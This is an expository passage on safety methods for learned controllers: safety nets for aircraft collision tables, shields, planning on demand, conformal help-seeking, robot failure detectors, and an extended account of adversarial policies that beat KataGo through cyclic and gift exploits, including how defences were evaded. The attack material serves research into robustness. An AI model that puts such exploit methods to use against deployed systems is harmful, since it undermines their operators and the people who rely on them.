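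Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They trained the networks to choose the table's best advisory, without reproducing its action values, and then compared the two at every grid point. Overfitting was no concern, since the networks would never face a grid point that they hadn't trained on. The results, published in August 2026, were as follows:

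| System | Grid points where the network agrees | Networks | Stored exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB | 4.8 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

VerticalCAS needs far more memory because it has about 36 million grid points, so an error rate of 2.23% produces more than 800,000 exceptions. Both systems would fit into the 512 megabytes of a recent flight computer and produce an advisory in well under a thousandth of a second.

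Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gigabytes that the real ACAS X would need, which makes the savings look larger than they are. Julian and Kochenderfer reported sizes of 40.6 megabytes and 1.22 gigabytes for the simplified tables, so the safety nets are only about eight and five times smaller. Even these ratios overstate the savings, because the tables store a value for every advisory and a safety net returns only the best one. A plain list with one byte for the best advisory at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the corresponding safety nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would cut the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB. So far, their work is better evidence that a hybrid can match a table exactly than that it saves memory.

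Instead of using the network, Boniol and colleagues store the best advisories in a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions in which branches with identical outcomes share storage. The diagram reproduces the table exactly, and one covering about 90 million states needed fewer than 500,000 nodes. If an exact method is small and fast enough, there is little reason to accept an approximation and then correct it.

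Both approaches discard the action values. ACAS Xu averages these values over several possible positions when the sensors leave the intruder's position uncertain, and it combines the values for each intruder when there are several. A system that stores only the best advisory would need another way to handle these cases.

The guarantee is also narrow. Christensen and colleagues checked individual grid points, and in flight their system rounds every state to the nearest one. They describe an earlier safety net for ACAS Xu that compared the network with the table over whole regions between the grid points, but only at fixed speeds and with the aircraft already at the same height. Most importantly, a safety net guarantees agreement with the table, so it will reproduce any unsafe advice the table contains.

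### Shields and backup controllers

The methods so far require someone to analyse the network or compare it with a reference. A run-time shield leaves the network unexamined and checks each action before the agent carries it out. The designer first finds a set $S$ of states from which the agent can always stay out of trouble. In each state $s$ in this set, the shield permits only the actions

$$A_S(s) = \{\,a : P(s' \mid s,a) = 0 \text{ for every state } s' \text{ outside } S\,\}$$

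and the agent takes whichever of these its estimate rates highest. To find $S$, a computer starts with all states that aren't already disasters and removes any state in which no action is certain to keep the agent inside the set. Each removal may leave other states without a permitted action, so it repeats the process until nothing more drops out.

Jeannin and colleagues used similar logic to compute the safe regions for ACAS X. Because the system can issue a new advisory every second, they counted "clear of conflict" as safe only if at least one safe advisory would still be available a second later.

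A backup controller is a simple, well-understood controller that can bring the system to safety from a known set of states. The learned policy has control until one more step might take the system out of that set, and then the backup takes over. Suppose the delivery robot is heading for a stairwell at 2 metres per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and makes a decision every half second. It needs $2^2/(2 \times 1) = 2$ metres to stop and travels 1 metre before its next decision, so it can safely follow its estimate for another half second if it is at least 3 metres from the stairs. Otherwise, the backup has to brake now.

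The backup prevents the robot from falling down the stairs whatever value the network assigns to driving on, so even a very large error in that estimate is harmless there. But a backup helps only if a safe action exists. A robot can stop on a corridor floor, while two aircraft that are already too close, head-on and at the same height, may have no manoeuvre left that would separate them. A shield for aircraft therefore has to intervene much earlier, when most encounters would still have ended harmlessly, so it produces more unnecessary alerts.

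### What a proof covers

Critics object that a proof applies only to the world its author has modelled. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres to stop, and a backup that waits until the stairs are less than 3 metres away will fail. The mathematics is still correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the robot has. Pilot delay and sensor error likewise made assumptions in the aircraft proofs false.

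Supporters can answer that a proof's assumptions are explicit, so engineers can test them, choose cautious values and monitor them in use. If the designer assumes the weaker brakes, the backup takes over at 5 metres and works on a wet floor too. The robot will then be slower near stairs, just as the more robust HorizontalCAS alerted more often. A weaker guarantee may also be enough for some purposes. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) bounds the probability of failure when failure can't be ruled out. This answer works for quantities such as speed, delay and braking force, which engineers know they have to measure, but it offers little protection from a hazard that nobody thought to include.

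The objection about scale is harder to answer. Aircraft encounters need only seven variables, and even that was nearly too many. An image of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, can take $2^{10{,}000}$ forms, and nobody can write down which ones show a situation where driving on would be fatal. A shield partly avoids this problem because it can work with a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, however large the network is. But if a second network estimates those quantities from a camera image, the guarantee depends on that network being right.

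By August 2026, the published safety nets did not yet cover full-scale ACAS Xu, the system for which researchers first proposed them. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table covering the full ACAS Xu standard would have about 1.2 billion states in each part, compared with 53,792 in each part of HorizontalCAS. They argue that checking every grid point would meet several requirements in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, which the agency is still revising. They also report that, across aviation, developers have fitted learned components into the usual certification process only up to the middle of its five criticality levels, for tasks such as reading runway signs.

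An agent that operates websites or writes software can't be checked against a table of correct answers, and no short list of variables describes every state it could face. Its developers can still enforce simple limits, such as blocking payments above a certain amount or backing up every file it may delete. These limits can make particular losses impossible or reversible without any proof about the network. They can't cover harms that depend on meaning, such as an email that reveals a secret, because a program would itself need a learned estimate to recognise every such email.

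## The case for deciding each time whether to plan

Engineers have to write a payment limit or a shield in advance, so it covers only the dangers they can define. Other researchers would leave more of the judgement to the agent, which would estimate in each situation whether planning is likely to improve its decision enough to justify the time and computation it takes.

The delivery robot in the earlier example makes 999 steering decisions on open floor, where a mistake loses 0.001, and one beside a stairwell, where a mistake loses 100. If planning itself loses 0.01 per decision, planning all 1,000 decisions loses 10 and saves at most 1 on the open floor. Planning only beside the stairwell loses 0.01 and may save 100, but the robot has to recognise which decision needs planning.

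### The value of a computation

The idea of choosing computations by how much they should improve the final decision goes back to 1968. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, credit it to James Matheson and I. J. Good, who proposed it separately. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used it to build a game program that treated each search step as a decision, weighing the step's benefit against the computation it required.

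Suppose the action that currently looks best has an estimated value of $\alpha$, and a computation would revise the estimate of some other action. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of the revised estimate, the expected benefit is

$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty} (x-\alpha)\,p(x)\,dx$$

The integral starts at $\alpha$ because a revised estimate below $\alpha$ leaves the choice unchanged. The computation's value is this benefit minus its cost. The agent keeps running the computation with the highest value until no computation has a positive value, and then it acts.

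The robot at the fork rates the road at 7.6 and the bridge at 7.2. Suppose it can first simulate the bridge, and expects the result to move the bridge's estimate to 8.2 or 6.2 with equal probability. At 8.2 it would switch to the bridge and expect 0.6 more than the road offers. At 6.2 it would still take the road and gain nothing. The expected benefit is therefore 0.3, and the simulation is worth running if the time and computation it uses are worth less than that. If the simulation could move the estimate only to 7.5 or 6.9, the robot would take the road either way, so even a quick simulation would be wasted.

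Under this rule, the agent evaluates each computation as if it were the last, so it can stop too early. Suppose the robot can run up to two simulations, each of which lowers its utility by 0.01 and moves the bridge's estimate up or down by 0.3. One simulation can't lift the estimate above 7.6, so a robot following the rule acts at once. But two upward revisions, which happen a quarter of the time, would raise the estimate to 7.8. If the robot runs the first simulation, and the second only if the first raises the estimate, it gains 0.05 on average from better choices and loses an average of 0.015 by running the simulations.

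Russell and Wefald acknowledged that their one-step assumption doesn't hold in general. Their program still soundly beat a standard search at the board game Othello while examining far fewer positions, with both programs using the same learned evaluation. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* describes a refined version that won six of eight games against a standard search to a depth of six moves. The refined version examined about 76,000 positions, while the standard search examined 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to measure its strength precisely, but the saving in computation is large.

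Hay and colleagues also proved that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. If learning the bridge's exact value would be worth 0.3 and each computation carries a penalty of 0.01, the robot should average at most 30. The usual selection rules in Monte Carlo tree search don't include such a stopping point. Hay and colleagues explain that these rules come from problems in which every trial is itself a real action, so there is no separate decision to stop trying and act.

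### How often a language-model agent should plan

Many language-model agents follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model reasons in words before every action. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested whether planning so often is worthwhile. They define the planning advantage as the expected gain from replacing the current plan with a new one:

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\bigl[V(c_t,p_t) - V(c_t,p_{t-1})\bigr]$$

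Here $c_t$ is the information the agent has at step $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is its existing plan, $p_t$ is a newly written one, and $V$ is the expected future reward from acting on a given plan. The advantage is negative if new plans tend to be worse than the old one.

They weigh this against three costs. The first is for generating tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces, and it rises with each token. The second is time, which matters to a robot but not in their games, where nothing changes until the agent acts. The third is instability, because an agent that keeps changing plans may finish none of them. In their formula, this cost grows with the frequency of planning and shrinks as the plans get better, so perfect plans would cause no instability.

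The experiments used two game worlds. In a graph-search task, the agent moves between connected points towards a target but sees only the nearby connections, so it runs into dead ends. Crafter is a simplified Minecraft-like survival game with 22 achievements, such as making tools and collecting diamonds. Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, played each task 100 times at each of several planning frequencies. It generally did best at an intermediate frequency. In the graph search, the agent doubled back most often when it planned at every step, but it also doubled back a lot when it never planned.

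The researchers then tried asking the model to plan only when necessary. This didn't work reliably, because the model tended to plan either always or never. So they trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the choice. It first imitated 1,024 Crafter games in which the 70B model had planned at varying intervals, then practised by reinforcement learning. At each turn it could write a new plan before its action or just act. The table gives the Crafter results, with scores as a share of the maximum reward:

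| Model | Planning | Score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation | When the model chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | When the model chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
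| 8B, both | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, both | When the model chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The fully trained 8B model scored slightly higher than the best 70B version while using 85% fewer tokens. With reinforcement learning alone, planning hurt performance, so the model seems to have needed examples of useful plans first.

These results support planning at some steps and not others, but they are weaker evidence that the agent chooses the right steps. The comparison does not include an 8B model with the same training that plans on a fixed schedule, such as every four steps. The gain from 0.298 to 0.387 could therefore come from planning at all rather than from planning at well-chosen steps. Some direct evidence on timing comes from a separate language model, which judged that the trained agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and had good reason to replace another 41%, compared with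 16% and 35% after imitation alone. About two in five of the trained agent's plans were still neither finished in time nor replaced for a good reason.

The best frequency also depends on the model. Without training, the 8B model did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, did best in the graph search when it made about one plan or none, probably because the task was too easy for it to need one. When the researchers penalized the 8B model for every token of planning, it planned less and scored about the same. They suggest that its policy had absorbed much of the planning, as in amortized planning.

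Experiments with small models in game worlds can show that more planning isn't always better, and that a model can learn to plan less without losing much performance. But they can't establish how often current agents should plan, because those agents are far more capable and probably write better plans. None of the agents tested completed Crafter on its own, although the trained agent did so with plans written by a person. A poor decision in Crafter also only lowers a game score, so the experiments don't test whether an agent would stop to plan before a rare and irreversible mistake.

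### Disagreement and confidence

An agent can judge the value of planning only if it has some idea of how wrong its estimate might be. One way to get this is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but they are freer to differ where data are scarce.

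Suppose five networks rate the bridge at 6.0, 6.8, 7.0, 7.9 and 8.3, and all of them rate the road at 7.6. The bridge's average is 7.2, so the robot would take the road. But two of the five networks rate the bridge higher than the road, by 0.3 and 0.7. If each network is equally likely to be right, learning which one is right would raise the robot's expected score by $(0.3+0.7)/5 = 0.2$. The robot should plan if it can find this out while lowering its score by less than 0.2.

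This method fails when the networks agree on a wrong answer. Five networks trained on the same 1,000 safe crossings will probably all rate the bridge highly, because their data includes no collapses.

Sampling one language model several times takes less computation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have a model propose several next steps in a reasoning problem and measure how much the steps differ in meaning. If the steps are nearly the same, the search keeps only the most promising ones and explores fewer continuations of each. With Qwen3-32B and Monte Carlo tree search, this cut the computation on a set of maths problems from about 134,000 tokens to 14,000, and accuracy went from 88% to 89%. Most other savings were smaller, and in some tests accuracy fell by one to three percentage points.

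Huang and colleagues say that similar proposals show only redundancy. If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, its proposals will have a low spread, so the method will search least where the model is consistently wrong. Searching less may do little harm if more samples would only repeat the mistake, but a person or an outside tool might have caught it.

The agent can also state its confidence directly. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right in 90% of the decisions to which it gives 90% confidence. Calibration is useful, but the agent also has to be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions, gives each 98% confidence, and gets all 960 routine ones and half of the 40 difficult ones right. It is right 980 times, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help identify the 40 decisions that need planning.

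Language models often fail at this when they assess their own work. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes their well-documented tendency to score mediocre or invented reasoning highly. The paper's search method therefore asks the model how much the latest step has added, and adds that amount to the previous step's score. A web search that finds nothing new should then get no credit, even if the model judges that it is close to an answer. The paper reports that the method, on a small budget, outperformed repeated independent attempts with four times the resources.

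Scoring progress may make useless steps easier to spot, but the same model still does the scoring. If it overrates each of five steps by 0.1, the total is 0.5 too high. These errors matter more as the budget runs out, because the method increasingly favors the highest-scoring branches. When two branches score 0.8 and 0.4, it picks the higher-scoring one 67% of the time with a full budget and 94% with a quarter of the budget left.

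### Asking for help when several options remain

Conformal prediction is a way to get a guarantee from confidence scores that may be badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a system called KnowNo. Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability, and KnowNo removes the improbable ones. If one step is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

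To decide what counts as improbable, the developers collect example scenarios and record the correct step in each. A scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct step, so a high score means the model did badly. For a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ with $N$ examples, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$ in ascending order. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

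With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.4 to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.1, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct option is still on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model leaves more options on the list, so the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reached its target success rates with 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

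In a task with several steps, the robot's actions affect what it sees next, so its later situations are no longer independent draws from the same source. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example and score it by the lowest confidence the robot assigns to a correct step.

The guarantee has other limits. It assumes that the person always answers correctly. It is also an average over scenarios, so a 90% success rate could mean 95% in nine-tenths of kitchens and 45% in the rest. And KnowNo uses the same threshold whether choosing the wrong bowl would only annoy someone or would start a fire, although the value of a computation would be much higher in the second case.

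Above all, the new scenarios must resemble the examples. If the robot moves to a hospital kitchen where the correct option's score exceeds 0.7 in 40% of scenarios instead of 10%, it will drop the correct option 40% of the time, and the procedure will not detect the increase. The robot may even ask less often if the model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar equipment.

### Detecting failure while a robot works

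Researchers have applied the same tools to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *SAFE* (2025) trains a separate detector on recorded runs, each labelled as a success or a failure. While the robot works, the detector scores how likely the task is to fail and raises an alarm when the score crosses a conformal threshold. The study then tests the detector on tasks outside its training data.

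*FailureSpot* (2026) shows why such a detector would be useful. It covers three robot policies on ten long manipulation tasks in simulation, with 50 attempts at each task. The policies succeeded in 81.4%, 61.4% and 53.8% of attempts. The study trains its detector on three of the tasks and tests it on the other seven. The detector has to identify when a run started to go wrong, because an alarm is of little use after the robot has dropped a glass.

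The conformal threshold in *FailureSpot* is set using successful runs of the three familiar tasks, so it limits how often the detector mistakes a normal run for a failure. It doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any given share of failures. On the seven new tasks, even the limit on false alarms isn't guaranteed, because normal runs of those tasks may look different from the familiar ones.

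A single warning sign also seems insufficient. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tested two signals on six real-world tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each policy. One detects many failures, including dangerous behaviour, while the other can give an earlier warning because it doesn't depend on the robot moving erratically. Each worked well on some tasks, but only the two combined worked well on nearly all. Because a change in conditions may disrupt both the robot and its failure detector, *SAFECAST* (2026) trains the detector on deliberately altered examples to make it more robust.

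False alarms become a bigger problem as the agent improves. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. If a robot fails in 186 of 1,000 runs, like the best policy in *FailureSpot*, the detector gives about 149 correct alarms and 81 false ones. If the robot fails only once in 1,000 runs, the detector gives about 125 false alarms for every correct one, and the people who answer them may stop paying attention.

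### Is the decision to skip planning another shortcut?

Critics of this approach argue that it is circular. An agent that skips planning because its estimate looks reliable is relying on a second estimate, of how reliable the first one is, and it learned both from much the same experience. If it used careful planning to decide whether to plan, it would also need to judge whether that extra planning was worthwhile.

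Choosing computations perfectly is also very hard, and can be harder than the computations themselves. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, give the example of a robot that looks for metals at three sites but has time for only some of its tests. Its best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. The number of such conditional plans grows very quickly with the number of sites. They proved that the general problem is NP-hard even when a single test settles the value of each action, so nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case.

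Supporters reply that a rough rule for deciding whether to plan is worthwhile if it saves more computation than it uses, as Russell and Wefald's did in Othello. The rule can also be learned. The value of the information from a computation lies between two simpler quantities, its value if the agent stops right afterwards and the value of perfect information. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) presents a method that learns from practice how to estimate the value from these limits. This answers the objection about endless regress, because the agent makes one quick judgement about whether to plan and doesn't deliberate about that judgement.

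Another reply is that detecting an unfamiliar situation can be easier than working out what to do in it. The robot can detect that it has never crossed a bridge without being able to estimate the value of crossing one.

Neither reply deals with errors that both judgements share. After 1,000 safe crossings, the bridge looks familiar to the robot, and the robot's estimate looks reliable. The formula for the value of a computation uses the robot's own beliefs about what the computation might find. If those beliefs leave out the possibility of a collapse, the formula assigns a value of zero to thinking about the bridge.

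The best remedy is probably for the developer to require the agent to plan or ask before any dangerous action, such as deleting data, sending money or entering a place it can't leave, however confident it is. The agent would then decide for itself whether to plan only when a mistake would do little harm. The developer would again have to list the dangerous actions in advance, but the list can be much cruder than a proof that the agent behaves safely, because including a harmless action only causes some unnecessary planning.

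### When many agents ask at once

If the agent's fallback is to ask a person, someone has to be available to answer. Suppose ten operators supervise 1,000 vehicles and need one minute for each request, so they can answer 600 an hour. On a normal day the vehicles make 200 requests an hour, and few have to wait. Then something confuses all the vehicles at once, and the rate rises to 1,200. After one hour the queue contains 600 requests, and a vehicle that joins it will wait another hour for an answer. Staffing for three times the normal rate assumed that vehicles get confused at different times for different reasons.

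Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars stopped mid-ride across the city.

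Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so readers can't tell from it how much of the trouble the backlog caused. The company attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut. Axios, in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), reported that the cut also knocked out cellular networks, which cars need to reach a remote operator. It also warned that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake or a fire.

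Stopping to wait is also less safe for a fleet than for one car. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they worked well in smaller power cuts. It is now giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This makes sense in terms of the value of a computation, because a car waits longer for an answer when the queue is long, and so should ask only about decisions where the answer matters more. But the queue is longest when conditions are most unusual, which is also when the car's own estimate has been tested least.

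## Whether more search corrects a wrong estimate

Stopping to plan is worthwhile only if planning corrects the wrong estimate. People who favour search expect that it usually will, given an accurate model and enough depth. Those who favour acting on the estimate alone expect search to matter less as networks improve, because a strong network should make few serious errors. Engineers who want verified limits expect some errors to remain after any practical amount of search, because the search relies on the same estimate. Those who would decide case by case expect more search to help in some situations and to waste effort, or even do harm, in others.

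Board games are good for comparing these predictions because the program has the exact rules. When it loses, the cause must be the estimate or how the search uses it.

### The attacks on KataGo

The best evidence comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which reports attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and chooses moves with the same kind of tree search. Go players measure search in visits, which correspond to the simulations described earlier. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional without search, and that the program is better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

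In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A cyclic group is one that forms a closed ring around some enemy stones. In the attack, KataGo's opponent places a few stones and lets KataGo surround them, which creates the ring. The opponent then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the remaining empty points next to it. KataGo could save its stones by breaking out or by capturing part of the surrounding force, but it usually plays elsewhere until it is too late. The group is so large that losing it decides the game.

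A second network, the adversary, learned this trick when the researchers trained it to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, which they called the victim. The adversary played all its training games against the victim and learned only from its own moves. During search, it predicted the victim's replies with the victim's network, whereas a program in self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program and learned little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They then moved to later versions and raised the victim's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

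The adversary used 600 visits per move in the final test, with these results:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%, so the last two rows may not differ. But even the low end is more than half, and a search of that size takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

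The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about the level of a beginner on a public Go server. In a typical game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move, and a strong human in KataGo's position would also be well ahead. The adversary's moves work only if the opponent ignores the threat to the ring, which people easily notice. It beats KataGo, a program that beats every professional, because it learned to exploit one of KataGo's errors, but it learned very little else about Go.

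People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the server's strongest program, which was based on KataGo. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

### How much the extra search helped

The adversary's falling win rates suggest that search protected KataGo somewhat, but the effect may be smaller than they suggest. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies from the network alone, so its predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. An earlier version of the adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly won all of its test games.

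Wang and colleagues took ten games KataGo had lost and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions after a search of 1,600 visits. With 5,000 visits it preferred a winning move in two of them, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

However, those games came from an earlier adversary that had trained against victims with at most 256 visits. The final adversary had faced much deeper searches, and its traps took more moves to complete. In a sample of 25 games from each, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 for the earlier adversary. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits for each, but it chose a losing move in all five.

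If the errors had stayed the same, more search would have removed many of them. But the adversary could look for new ones just beyond the reach of the search it trained against.

### Why a search can miss the refutation

KataGo's search examines only a tiny share of the possible continuations, and the network determines which ones. If the network misjudges a position, it often also underrates the moves that would expose the error, so the search rarely tries them.

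The selection rule from the section on search shows how rarely. Suppose KataGo's search reaches a position where the opponent is to move. The network expects the opponent to score 5% after an ordinary reply. There is another reply that wins, but the network gives it a prior of 0.001 and expects the opponent to score only 1% after it. With the rule's constant $c$ set to 1, the search next tries the winning reply when

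$$0.01 + \frac{0.001\sqrt{N}}{1+n} \;>\; 0.05 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to the position so far and $n$ is the number that tried this reply. The search tries it for the first time after about 3,300 visits. If the network also misjudges the positions that follow, the estimate stays at 1%, and the hundredth try comes only after about 16 million visits. The number of tries grows roughly with the square root of the total.

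A refutation that needs two unlikely moves is much harder to find. The search must visit the position after the first move about 3,300 times before it tries the second, which takes about 17 billion visits even if KataGo has only one reply in between. These numbers are invented, but they show how a search of a billion visits could miss a sequence that a person sees immediately.

The search also averages the network's estimates over many positions, which removes some kinds of error and leaves others. Suppose the estimates have a typical error of $\sigma$, and the errors in any two positions have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error in the average of $n$ estimates is

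$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the errors are independent, averaging 10,000 positions reduces the error to 0.001. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the error is still 0.07, and averaging more positions would not reduce it further.

KataGo's errors in the cyclic positions are correlated. The network treats the doomed ring as safe until it is captured, so it overrates nearly every position the search reaches before then. This error doesn't cancel out as one shared by every move would, because a move that saves the ring leads to positions that really are won. The network rates both kinds of position at around 99%, so small, irrelevant differences decide whether the search saves the ring. In many games KataGo's confidence stays above 99% until one move before the capture.

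### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to correct the estimate by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions, and the resulting networks learned to beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this and two other defences would hold against adversaries that could adapt to them.

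Their second defence repeated the process in rounds. In each round they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. After nine rounds, the victim could beat every adversary from earlier rounds.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, and that this might fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program by self-play with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits per move.

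New adversaries beat all three:

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. This attack works less well than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searches more deeply.

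The defences did make attacks harder. The original adversary won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, and no later adversary did as well against a defended version of KataGo at that depth or beyond. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the victim's computation, won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so search and training together defended well against it. The adversary that won 42% at 65,536 visits was trained with about a quarter of the victim's computation.

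But the successful attacks were mostly new versions of the old one, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. A person who understands the danger of a surrounded ring would recognise them all. The networks seem to have learned to handle the particular rings they trained on. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because copies of a program share its misjudgements and so rarely exploit them, but they didn't test this directly. The newest network in their study is from May 2024, so the win rates don't cover later versions of KataGo.

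These results count against the idea that a stronger network leaves few serious errors for search to correct. They also limit the case for search, since even very large searches missed an error that an amateur can see. A fixed rule did better against one trick. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. When they forbade KataGo to pass unless its territory was provably safe, that adversary lost every game. But the rule covered only passing, and the cyclic adversary beat the version of KataGo that followed it. The rule also created a new weakness, because in some positions every move except passing loses stones.

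### When deeper search makes decisions worse

More search improved KataGo, but not enough. In some games, more search makes decisions worse, which researchers call lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) traces its discovery to Beal, Nau and Pearl in the early 1980s. All three studied minimax search, which scores the positions a fixed number of moves ahead and works backwards, assuming each player picks their best move.

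A simple game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose every position offers two moves, and the positions they lead to are won or lost independently of each other. An evaluator labels positions as won or lost for the player to move, and it is wrong 10% of the time. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. If the evaluator mislabels either of those, the lost position looks won, which happens with probability

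$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

A won position looks lost only if the evaluator misses every winning move, which happens about 7% of the time. If 62% of positions are won, a share that stays the same at every level of this game, the search is wrong 11.7% of the time after one step of lookahead, 14.1% after two and about 25% after six, so the player would do better to use the evaluator without searching.

This is consistent with the lookahead bound, which falls with depth only because of discounting. This game has no discounting, and a single wrong label is already the largest error it allows, so the bound does not rule out errors becoming more frequent.

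Real games rarely behave this way because nearby positions tend to have related values. If a chess player is a rook ahead, most quiet moves lead to positions where that player is still a rook ahead. Nguyen and Ramanujan report that later models in which neighbouring positions were related showed no pathology. They also describe a 2010 analysis in which Nau and others found the effect strongest when each position offers many moves, when nearby positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation has few distinct scores. Nau and others found the effect in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but did not find it to be a general problem in real games.

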